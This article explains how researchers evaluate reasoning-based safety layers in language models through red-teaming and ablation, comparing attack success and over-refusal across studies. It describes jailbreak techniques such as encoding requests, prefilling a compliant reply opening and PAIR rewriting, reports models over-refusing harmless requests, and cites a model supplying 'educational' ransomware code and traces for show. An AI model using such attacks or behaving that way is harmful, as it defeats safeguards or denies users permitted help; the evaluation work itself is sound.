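# Red-teaming and ablation as tests of deliberative safety layers in language models

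## What deliberative safety layers are and what a test must compare

A deliberative safety layer is any part of a language model system that reasons in writing about whether and how to answer a request before the user receives an answer. It can be a trained behavior, a procedure added at run time, or a separate model that reviews requests and answers. Each is meant to make the system break its rules less often by having it work through them first. Researchers test whether this works by attacking such systems (red-teaming) and by removing or altering the deliberation to see what changes (ablation).

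The behaviour being tested is mostly refusal. Developers train chat models to turn down requests for help with weapons, fraud and the like. The bluntest response is a one-line apology that offers no help, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls a hard refusal. A jailbreak is an input written to get the forbidden help anyway. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the attacker usually starts from a plainly harmful request and either transforms it, for instance by adding text or encoding it, or changes the settings under which the system runs. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out where it misbehaves. It began as a qualitative search for weaknesses, but researchers increasingly use it to produce quantitative results. For that they need a judge, a person or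 program that labels each response as a successful or failed attack.

Since 2024, many models have also written out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI describes o1, which it released that year, as a model that "thinks before it answers". Such models are called reasoning models, and the text they write while thinking is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a model that receives a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *z*, and then writes an answer *y* that depends on both. A set *S* of safety specifications, meaning written rules, defines what is acceptable, and a check *V*(*S*, *x*, *y*) returns 1 if the answer is safe for that prompt and 0 if it is not. The check does not include *z*, so a model can pass despite bad reasoning or fail despite good reasoning, and counting passes does not show whether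 *z* affected *y*.

### Deliberation in training, at run time and in a guard model

The standard example of deliberation trained into a model is o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a reasoning trace in which a user asks for payment methods that the police could not track, encoding the request and adding instructions meant to make the model comply. In the trace, the model decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the relevant policy and refuses. The policy was not supplied in the conversation because the model had already learned it in training.

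Training is expensive, though, and rules change, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, add the deliberation at run time and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their procedure, Align3, steers the trace of an existing reasoning model. It starts with the rules for being helpful in a particular setting, such as a children's story generator or a travel planner. When the model is about to finish reasoning, the procedure inserts the safety rules and has the model revise its reasoning against them. The model then does a final check against all the rules before answering. The procedure runs in a single pass, and on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, it increased the average output only from 1,550 to 1,832 tokens (word fragments). Self-Refine, an older method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, used more than 37,000 tokens on the version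 of Qwen3-14B that does not write a trace.

A guard model is separate from the model that answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, which may be a user's message, an answer or a whole chat, and produces reasoning followed by a verdict. The developer decides how to act on the verdict. An ordinary safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new training. With a reasoning guard, the developer edits the policy text instead. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computation. In its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, but safety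 reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computation in some launches.

These forms can operate together. A commercial chatbot may be trained to deliberate and also have a guard model, which can make it hard to tell which of the two stopped an attack.

### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

Most of the later research responds in some way to deliberative alignment, a training method that OpenAI published in December 2024. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier safety training for making models respond at once, however difficult the case, and for making them infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings steer the training, and in Constitutional AI, a model's ratings do. Both methods use the written rules to produce the labels and never give the text to the model being trained, whereas deliberative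 alignment does.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all. This model can think at length but has no particular habit of thinking about rules.
2. It assembles prompts, each with a safety category, and places the specification for that category in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The helpful-only model then writes a trace and an answer. Since the rules are in front of it, the trace can cite them.
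3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the specification from those that remain, leaving the bare request, a trace that refers to rules no longer present, and the answer.
4. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate these examples. To reproduce a trace that cites an absent rule, it has to have absorbed the rule, so this stage teaches both the content of the specification and the habit of consulting it.
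5. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses to safety prompts, and a grader with access to the rules scores them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

No human writes the traces or answers. BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains that the last stage resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, but with an AI judge instead of human labellers.

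According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects for the quality of the reasoning when it builds the fine-tuning data but avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to produce it for show. Yuan and colleagues report that the method that replaced this one in GPT-5 also scores only the prompt and the final response. Leaving the reasoning trace ungraded removes one incentive to fake it but does not establish that the trace governs the answer.

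OpenAI's main claim was that the o1 models resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. It tested resistance by applying jailbreaks to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and mistaken refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. One might have expected greater resistance to come with more mistaken refusals. Guan and colleagues went further, writing of training models to be "right for the right reasons".

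That result was striking in 2024, but it is best seen as a starting point. Astral Codex Ten noted that o1 still scored only about 95% on OpenAI's own graph, on what ought to be the easy part of the problem. The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that the jailbreaks in the test dated from when models did not deliberate, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself were still to come. Others have since built open versions of the method. *STAR-1* (2025) uses eight safety categories, writes a policy for each from AI companies' published rules, and pairs 41,000 instructions with the matching policies to generate reasoning traces and answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the 41,000-example set to train six small models on traces from larger reasoning models. The small models learned the style of reasoning but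 still gave some unsafe answers, and a bigger, safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The double claim for o1 needs two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, that obtain a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses:

ASR = harmful answers obtained ÷ harmful requests or attacks tried

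over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tried

A test must report both the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate, because a useless model can get a perfect score on either one alone. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that answers everything has the opposite scores. A deliberative layer can make a model refuse more often without improving its judgement, because a model that repeatedly checks for a violated rule will tend to find one.

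Real models come close to this. Zhang and colleagues gave 33 models written rules for five settings and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Their safety score is the share of responses that broke no safety rule. Their behavioural score is the average share of helpfulness rules that a response satisfied. This is a broader measure than over-refusal, though frequent refusals lower it. The combined score gives an unsafe response 0 and a safe one 0.3 + 0.7*r*, where *r* is the share of helpfulness rules satisfied.

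| Model | Safety score (%) | Behavioural score (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 79.3 | 27.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 68.1 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| STAIR-Llama-3.1-8B-DPO-3 | 89.3 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | 93.7 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (later test) | 96.8 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The one-billion-parameter Llama scores higher on safety than a Llama model seventy times its size, but it is the least helpful of the 33 models. STAIR, a reasoning model with explicit safety training, reaches 89% partly by refusing risky questions often. The GPT-5 models also score high on safety, but without refusing so often. Under the combined score, a model that refused everything would get 30% if its refusals satisfied no helpfulness rule. The choice of 0.3 is a judgement about how much safety is worth without helpfulness. Other researchers use safety calibration, which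 is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure.

Refusals are an imperfect measure of safety. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", answers that stay general where detail would be dangerous. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would mark such an answer as a safety failure, while one that looks for harmful content would pass it.

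### What the same system would have done without deliberating

Suppose both rates are good. Did the deliberation make them so? That is a causal question, and it has the form of a question about a medical treatment: what would the same system have done, with the same requests and the same judge, if it had not deliberated? The effect of the layer on harmful requests is then

ASR without deliberation − ASR with deliberation

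with the corresponding difference for over-refusal alongside it. Chouldechova and colleagues use the comparison with medicine to make a related point about attack rates. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years and 40% on the standard treatment do, the gap means something only because both figures concern the same outcome over the same period. Had the researchers followed one group for two years and the other for three, nobody would accept the result, yet red-teaming studies make comparisons of that sort fairly often.

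How to remove a safety layer for comparison depends on the layer. A developer can switch off a guard model or stop inserting the Align3 instructions. Deliberative alignment cannot be switched off this way, because fine-tuning has put the rules in the model's weights. A researcher can prevent the model from writing a reasoning trace, but the effects of fine-tuning remain, and a model that still refuses just as often may be relying on them. The researcher can instead train a second model without the safety reasoning. This removes what the training taught as well as the reasoning trace, so it tests something somewhat different.

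The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o does neither. The two differ in much besides deliberative alignment, and Yuan and colleagues show how far such a comparison can mislead, although their own subject was whether safe-completion training beats refusal training. They made the comparison twice. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, data and general ability as well as in safety training; a second pair of models, built for the experiment, differed only in safety training. On malicious prompts GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 10 percentage points. In the matched pair, safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same. Anyone who had seen only the production models would have credited the new training with a gain that the controlled experiment does not reproduce. It may be, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, that stronger models make better use of the method, but the production comparison cannot separate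 that from the other differences. (Both models in the matched pair reason before answering, so even this experiment does not isolate deliberation. Guan and colleagues did run ablations of their training stages, which a later section takes up.)

Reading the traces can't establish whether the deliberation produced the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang found that their student models' unsafe answers also tended to come with reasoning. Measured inside the network, the unsafe responses were closer than the safe ones to the student model before deliberative fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a model learning to write out deliberation while its earlier habits still determine the answer. The researchers also sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests on which a model had failed, more than half of the eight were safe. One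 response per request is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave with or without deliberation.

Red-teaming alone measures how often attacks succeed with the layer in place, but not how often they would succeed without it. If 5 attacks in 100 succeed, the layer may have stopped the other 95, the underlying model may have refused most of them anyway, or a filter may have caught them before any reasoning took place. Such filters prevented Zhang and colleagues from testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, because the vendor's guards blocked a substantial number of prompts and returned errors. Counting those errors as refusals would have attributed the guards' blocks to the model.

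Ablation has the opposite weakness if the researcher uses only plain requests. Almost any modern model will refuse an open request for a bomb recipe. If it refuses 99 of 100 such requests with its trace and 98 without, the researcher learns almost nothing about the trace, because there was hardly any room for it to improve the refusal rate. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues made their harmful prompts harder by rewriting them with tactics that real users have tried on chatbots. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the same technical question about igniting pyrotechnics in two wordings. When the wording sounded suspicious, the model cited its policy in the trace and refused. When the wording was neutral, it answered in full, and the published excerpt of that trace contains engineering but no mention of policy. An ablation using only the suspicious wording would have tested the layer where refusal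 was easiest and missed the case where the layer failed.

A test must therefore run the same attacks on the same model with and without deliberation. Zhang and colleagues came close to this design. Qwen3-14B had a safety score of 64.3% with its reasoning trace suppressed, 70.0% with ordinary thinking, and 76.4% with Align3. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model, suppressing the trace raised the safety score slightly, from 53.7% to 55.5%. Both models faced attacks from a fixed set, and no attacker revised them after seeing how either model responded.

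## Comparing models with reasoning on and off

The simplest way to look for an effect of deliberation is to give the same prompts to a model that reasons and to one that does not. Some researchers compare a reasoning model with a model from the same developer that answers without reasoning first, usually called an instruct model. Others use a hybrid model, which can run with reasoning on or off, and test it both ways. Using a hybrid model is the stricter test because the weights stay the same, whereas two separate models also differ in whatever else the developer changed. But many reasoning models don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so researchers often have to compare separate models.

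### Five matched pairs

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, covers 18 models from eight providers: eight reasoning models, nine instruct models and one uncensored model. Ten of them form five pairs for comparing responses with and without reasoning. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench. HarmBench includes cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, while OR-Bench's prompts resemble harmful requests closely enough to provoke needless refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the main judge and labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance.

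The study scores models by safety calibration, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The score ranges from −1 for a model that decides every case wrongly to +1 for one that decides every case correctly. Medical statisticians call the same quantity Youden's J and use it to rate diagnostic tests.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, refused 96% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 Mini, the instruct model paired with it, refused 90% and 7%, which is 6 and 42 percentage points lower. Calibration is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so o4-mini scores 0.47 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.83. Among 17 models (an eighteenth, distilled model was tested separately), o4-mini ranks third and GPT-4.1 Mini seventh by refusal of harmful prompts alone. By calibration, GPT-4.1 Mini ranks first and o4-mini sixteenth.

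In the table, the reasoning model's figure comes first in each cell. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

| Pair (reasoning / instruct) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 85 / 78 | 14 / 24 | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 / 75 | 4 / 3 | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 |
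| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91 / 97 | 39 / 32 | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89 / 95 | 46 / 31 | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 / 90 | 49 / 7 | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 |

Reasoning therefore brought no gain in calibration in four of the five families. Calibration clearly fell in two, probably fell in Gemini, and was tied in the fourth. With 100 prompts per benchmark, the smallest true difference the study could detect four times in five was about 0.14. The researchers therefore class Gemini's −0.13 as no clear difference, although its confidence interval, from −0.20 to −0.06, excludes zero. DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.17 is only slightly above that threshold. When the researchers made the models' sampling more random, on 50 prompts per benchmark, R1's over-refusal rate doubled to 28% and its calibration fell to 0.60.

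The paper's central claim is that the choice of metric decides whether reasoning looks safe, and it says this holds for the Qwen3, Gemini and OpenAI pairs. Its own refusal rates contradict this. In the Qwen3 and Gemini pairs, the instruct model refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, so it wins on either measure. R1 beats V3 on both. The winner changes with the metric only in the OpenAI pair, and there the result also depends on the weight given to each type of error. The paper's formula treats answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. With a weight of 0.9 on refusing harmful prompts and 0.1 on over-refusal, o4-mini scores 0.812 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.806.

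It is better to publish both rates than to combine them into a single score, since no weighting is neutral. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports them separately. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A combined score could easily have hidden the second result.

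The choice of harmless prompts affects the score as much as the formula does. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced OR-Bench with 25 non-toxic questions from real ChatGPT users that had triggered OpenAI's moderation filter, and kept 25 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored a perfect 1.00. Twenty-five questions are too few to reveal small differences, but a model that refused half of such questions would almost certainly have refused at least one. o4-mini's high over-refusal rate therefore seems to come largely from prompts designed to provoke refusals.

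### Three kinds of trace

The content of the traces might explain why reasoning would help in one model family and hurt in others. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,844 traces into three types. In a deliberative trace, the model treats whether to help or refuse as an open question and considers both sides. In an assessment trace, it may mention risks or rules but treats the decision as obvious. A minimal trace contains little or no reasoning about safety.

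| Type of trace | Share of traces (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61 | 81 | 81 |
| Assessment | 18 | 61 | 97 |
| Minimal | 21 | 59 | 89 |

The paper calls assessment-only reasoning a "red flag" because models that reasoned this way answered 39% of the harmful prompts. But on the study's own measure of calibration, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, it scores almost as well as deliberation. Deliberative traces score 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, assessment-only traces 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58, and minimal traces 0.59 − 0.11 = 0.48. Models that deliberated refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anyone who cares mainly about missed harmful requests will still prefer deliberation, but these figures are weak evidence that it helps a model tell the two kinds of request apart.

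These results also don't show that deliberating caused the refusals. A model that would have refused anyway may be more likely to write a trace that dwells on the risks. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the pattern arose because deliberative traces came from different prompts, since it was almost unchanged on 297 prompts that drew both deliberative and assessment traces. But the contrasting traces came from different models, so differences between the models could still explain the pattern.

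How often a model deliberates does not reliably predict how well it decides whether to refuse. Qwen3 Thinking wrote deliberative traces 85% of the time and had the worst calibration of all 17 models. R1 wrote them 68% of the time and was the second-best calibrated reasoning model, after QwQ. On prompts where both models deliberated, R1 refused 95% of the harmful ones and answered 73% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3 refused 86% and answered 57%. For example, Qwen3 refused to suggest a marketing tactic that slightly bends the truth, while R1 offered ideas within the law. When asked for ransomware, Qwen3 deliberated about the harm and then supplied "educational" code.

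### R1's training and the attempt to suppress reasoning

To find out where R1's advantage comes from, the researchers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces through supervised fine-tuning. R1 was also trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score better than the others. In the run used for this comparison, R1 had a calibration of 0.77 and the distilled model 0.57. Both refused 8% of the harmless prompts, but R1 refused 85% of the harmful ones and the distilled model 65%. The distilled model's traces were longer, averaging 4,729 characters against R1's 3,533. Much like Pathmanathan and Huang's small student models, it had learned R1's way of writing but not its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless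 ones.

The paper's conclusion that R1's advantage "requires" GRPO is too strong, because R1 and the distilled model differ in other ways too. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the distilled model has 32 billion, and the distilled model started as a Qwen model. V3 is as large as R1 and scored only 0.55, so size alone doesn't produce good calibration, but V3's training differed from that of both other models. Reinforcement learning alone can't be sufficient either, since o4-mini and Qwen3 Thinking probably went through it too. The researchers suggest that the content of the reward matters. In R1's last training stage, a reward model scored the whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning trace, whereas OpenAI doesn't grade the trace during reinforcement learning in deliberative alignment. This explanation remains a hypothesis because no experiment in the study varies what is rewarded.

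Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a better controlled comparison of distillation in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Llama 3.3 70B against a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so the two models had the same size and architecture. The distilled version was less safe on all four benchmarks of harmful requests. On AirBench, which draws its prompts from government regulations and company policies, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0%, and on a test of whether a model would help run malicious code, it fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. However, jailbreak attempts succeeded less often on the distilled version (74.6%) than on the original (82.1%).

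These comparisons are all between models with different weights. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* also reports an attempt to remove the trace while keeping the weights the same, by instructing seven reasoning models to answer directly. Five kept reasoning. Of the two that complied, o4-mini's calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.54 to 0.52. The researchers infer that o4-mini's safe behaviour depends on its trace, while Gemini's is already in its weights.

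This inference is doubtful for o4-mini because scores also fell among the five models that ignored the instruction and kept writing traces. R1 lost 0.22, GPT-5 Mini 0.28 and GPT-5 Nano 0.31, about as much as o4-mini. The instruction itself evidently changed how these models responded, so its wording could account for part or all of o4-mini's loss.

### A study of 32 open models with the opposite headline

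In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei reached a much more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They used 4.6 million model calls to test 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful prompts that included 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, can all reason before answering. They take this as evidence of a "significant advantage" from reasoning and self-reflection.

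Their results include an attack that the 18-model study did not use. Some interfaces let the user write the opening of the model's reply, so an attacker can supply one that already agrees to a harmful request, and the model continues from there. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse what a user asks, so it prepares them badly for harmful text that appears to be their own. Against Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, the attack raised the ASR from 0.6% to 96.5%. Putting similar text at the end of the user's message added only 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points on average.

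Reasoning helped models resist an attack that controls the reply's opening, apparently because they had room to reconsider before the final answer. Under the stronger version of the attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to 35.2% of the prompts in AdvBench, one of the five prompt sets, with thinking off, and to none with thinking on. Across all the models, the attack success rate (ASR) was on average only 5.8 points lower with thinking on, and the attack still added 34.6 points to the ASR with thinking on.

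Li and colleagues ranked the models' safety by taking the highest ASR that any of these attacks achieved on each prompt set, then averaging the five figures. Controlling the reply's opening usually did the most damage, so the ranking largely measures resistance to that attack, where reasoning is most useful. The ranking also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two GPT-OSS models are hybrids, which the researchers attacked in both modes, and their worst-case scores therefore include runs with thinking off. They still ranked highest, which suggests that much of their safety comes from other parts of their training.

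Li and colleagues also count unsafe traces, so an attack succeeds if either the trace or the answer contains harmful material. The table gives results for four hybrid models on SorryBench, another of the prompt sets, when the attacker does not control the start of the reply.

| Model | Thinking on: trace or answer unsafe (%) | Thinking on: answer unsafe (%) | Thinking off: response unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
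| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.9 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.3 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Average | 16.3 | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Thinking raises the average from 9.3% to 16.3% when traces are counted, but only to 10.8% when answers alone are counted, so most of the apparent harm comes from the traces. Zhou and colleagues saw this in R1, which in one case listed several ways to break into an organisation's network before refusing. Whether such a case is a failure depends on who can read the trace. Anyone running an open model can read it, so counting traces makes sense there, but a commercial product may hide the trace from its users. The guard model used as judge also had a slight tendency to flag traces that discussed a harmful request only to reject it.

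### Explaining the disagreement

The 18-model study attributes its disagreement with Li and colleagues to the metric, since a model's ASR does not get worse when it refuses harmless requests. That criticism is fair and explains the o4-mini result, but it can't explain the Qwen3 and Gemini pairs, where the reasoning model did worse on harmful prompts too.

The two studies also score responses differently. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* counts refusals, whereas Li and colleagues count unsafe content. Gemma 3 27B, a Google instruct model and one of the few models in both studies, shows how much this can matter. It refused only 73% of the HarmBench prompts, which put it fourteenth of 17 in the 18-model study, yet Li and colleagues found it among the five safest of their 32. Some of its non-refusals may have been harmless answers to harmful questions. The same may be true of GPT-5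 Mini, which refused just 60%, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals.

The prompts also explain part of the disagreement. The 18-model study sent its HarmBench requests as ordinary user messages, and neither study found that thinking consistently helped with such messages. Li and colleagues' hybrid models mostly did worse with thinking on. In the 18-model study, the Qwen3 and Gemini reasoning models refused fewer harmful prompts than their non-reasoning partners, while the other three reasoning models refused more. Thinking helped consistently only when the attacker controlled the start of the reply. The two sets of results therefore conflict much less than their headline findings suggest, and the worst-case ranking matters little to a developer whose interface never lets users write the start of the model's reply.

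Changing the prompts can reverse the result for a single pair. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 with V3, the one pair in which the 18-model study found a gain. On AirBench, R1 gave safe responses more often than V3 (51.6% against 38.8%), and jailbreaks succeeded against it less often (73.9% against 84.6%). But in the tests with malicious code, R1 responded safely only 49.6% of the time, compared with 82.2% for V3. Prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions meant to override the model's task, also succeeded more often against R1 (40.2% against 34.3%). When both models gave unsafe answers, R1's tended to be more detailed and more useful to an attacker, which neither an ASR nor a calibration score measures.

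The choice of models also matters. Neither GPT-OSS nor Qwen3-Next is among the 18 models, and most of the 18, including o4-mini and the Gemini pair, are not among Li and colleagues' 32. Li and colleagues' ranking shows large differences between developers, which a study of five pairs is unlikely to reproduce.

### What a pair leaves uncontrolled

The models in each of the five pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ has 32 billion parameters and its partner has 72 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash is from a later generation than Gemini 2.0 Flash. R1 and V3 are the same size but had different post-training, the stage at which a developer teaches a model how to behave.

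The researchers consider the Qwen3 pair their strongest comparison because, they write, the two models share a base and a "thinking toggle". Both models were given the same 600 prompts, and the Instruct model was right more often on both harmful and harmless prompts. It was right in 103 cases where the Thinking model was wrong, and in 78.6% of those cases the Thinking model had written a deliberative trace. If the two models really were one set of weights with a switch, this would be strong evidence that thinking made the model's decisions worse.

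The Qwen3 Thinking and Instruct models in the 18-model study were almost certainly trained separately. According to Qwen, Qwen3 began in April 2025 with a single model that could switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. The developers abandoned this approach in July, writing in a statement reproduced by the cloud company Nebius (2025) that "we'll train Instruct and Thinking models separately" to get the best quality. Qwen states that the 235-billion-parameter Thinking model released that month supports only thinking mode, and that the Instruct model supports only non-thinking mode. The study gives no version numbers, so the identification is an inference from the model names, which match this later pair. The suppression experiment supports it, because Qwen3 Thinking kept reasoning when told to stop and, according to the paper, only o4-mini's reasoning could be turned off through the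 interface.

The loss of 0.22 therefore combines the effects of reasoning and separate post-training. The length limit may also have contributed. The study allowed reasoning models 4,000 tokens, while Qwen recommends 32,768 for most queries to the Thinking model. If a trace ran past the limit, the model never reached its answer, and the judge had to label an empty or unfinished response.

Provider filters are another possible source of error. The researchers accessed both models in each pair through the same intermediary, OpenRouter, and treat this as a control for filtering. This controls for any filtering by OpenRouter, but the company behind the models may still screen requests to one more strictly than requests to the other. The guards that kept Zhang, Li and colleagues from testing o4-mini may therefore have caused some of its refusals here, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

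### One model with a switch

Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off removes differences in size and post-training. Most of these comparisons have found models less safe with thinking on. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often in thinking mode on almost all the open models it tested, and that closed models showed the same pattern on attacks that had already worked on open ones. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models distilled from R1 on a set of jailbreak prompts and found them much safer with reasoning disabled. Zhang, Li and colleagues had found only a slight difference in the same direction for one of the three, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which a later section covers, also compares models with thinking on and off.

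Chen and colleagues then trained models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. Against PAIR, a method in which one model rewrites a harmful request until another answers it, the attack success rate across six reasoning models fell from 44–69% to below 4%. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the result doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to the new training. It does show that a model can reliably refuse such requests without first writing a reasoning trace.

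Even when a model has a switch for reasoning, comparing its two modes doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. Some models still reason in the visible answer when thinking is off. A hybrid model is also trained to respond in both modes, and its developer may have included more safety examples for one than for the other. That could be why GLM-4.5-Air was safer with thinking on, while the three Qwen3 models in the same test were safer with it off.

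## Removing parts of a safety layer

Switching a model's reasoning on and off tests deliberation only as a whole. Most safety layers have several parts, such as written rules, example traces, a reward for safe answers and a final check. A developer who wants to improve the layer, or make it cheaper, needs to know which parts matter. Researchers usually study this through component ablation. They build versions of the system that differ in one or more parts, then test every version on the same prompts with the same judge.

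Researchers have three ways to choose which versions of the system to test. Removing one part from the full system measures what is lost while the other parts remain. Adding one part to the bare system measures what that part does alone. Testing every combination gives both measurements, along with each part's effect alongside any subset of the others, but the number of versions doubles with each part, so three parts need eight versions and ten need 1,024. Many studies therefore report only leave-one-out results.

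Those figures can understate or overstate a part's contribution. Suppose a guard model and the main model's trained refusals stop exactly the same attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both would let those attacks through. If instead a final check works only when the trace has already quoted the relevant rule, removing either the check or the rule eliminates the whole benefit, so each appears responsible for all of it.

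How researchers remove a part also affects what the test shows. Disabling it in a finished system shows whether that system relies on it, but the remaining parts may then have to work in conditions they were not built for. Retraining without the part lets the rest adapt and shows whether the training recipe needs it. This requires a separate training run for each version, and ideally several, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

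### All eight versions of Align3

Align3, the run-time procedure that inserts rules into a model's trace, is unusually easy to ablate because it does not change the model's weights. Its three steps cover the helpfulness rules, the safety rules and a final audit against both. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with all eight combinations of these steps. As before, the combined score counts helpfulness only when the response is safe.

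| Steps used | Safety score (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary thinking) | 70.00 | 57.32 |
| Helpfulness | 72.33 | 59.44 |
| Safety | 72.67 | 58.70 |
| Audit | 71.87 | 59.26 |
| Helpfulness + safety | 75.73 | 61.98 |
| Helpfulness + audit | 73.80 | 60.85 |
| Safety + audit | 75.53 | 61.58 |
| All three | 76.40 | 62.92 |

All three steps together add 5.60 points to the combined score, but the safety step's contribution depends on how it is measured. Leaving it out of the full procedure lowers the score by 2.07 points, from 62.92 to 60.85, a larger drop than removing either of the other steps causes. Adding it alone to ordinary thinking raises the score by only 1.38 points, less than adding either of the others alone.

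A fairer measure of each step's contribution is the average gain it brings when the steps are added one at a time, in every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the members of a team. Three steps can be added in six orders. In the order helpfulness, safety, audit, for example, the score rises from 57.32 to 59.44, 61.98 and then 62.92, so the steps contribute 2.12, 2.54 and 0.94.

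| Order of adding the steps | Helpfulness | Safety | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, safety, audit | 2.12 | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Helpfulness, audit, safety | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.41 |
| Safety, helpfulness, audit | 3.28 | 1.38 | 0.94 |
| Safety, audit, helpfulness | 1.34 | 1.38 | 2.88 |
| Audit, helpfulness, safety | 1.59 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Audit, safety, helpfulness | 1.34 | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| **Average contribution** | **1.965** | **1.960** | **1.675** |
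| Leave-one-out loss | 1.34 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

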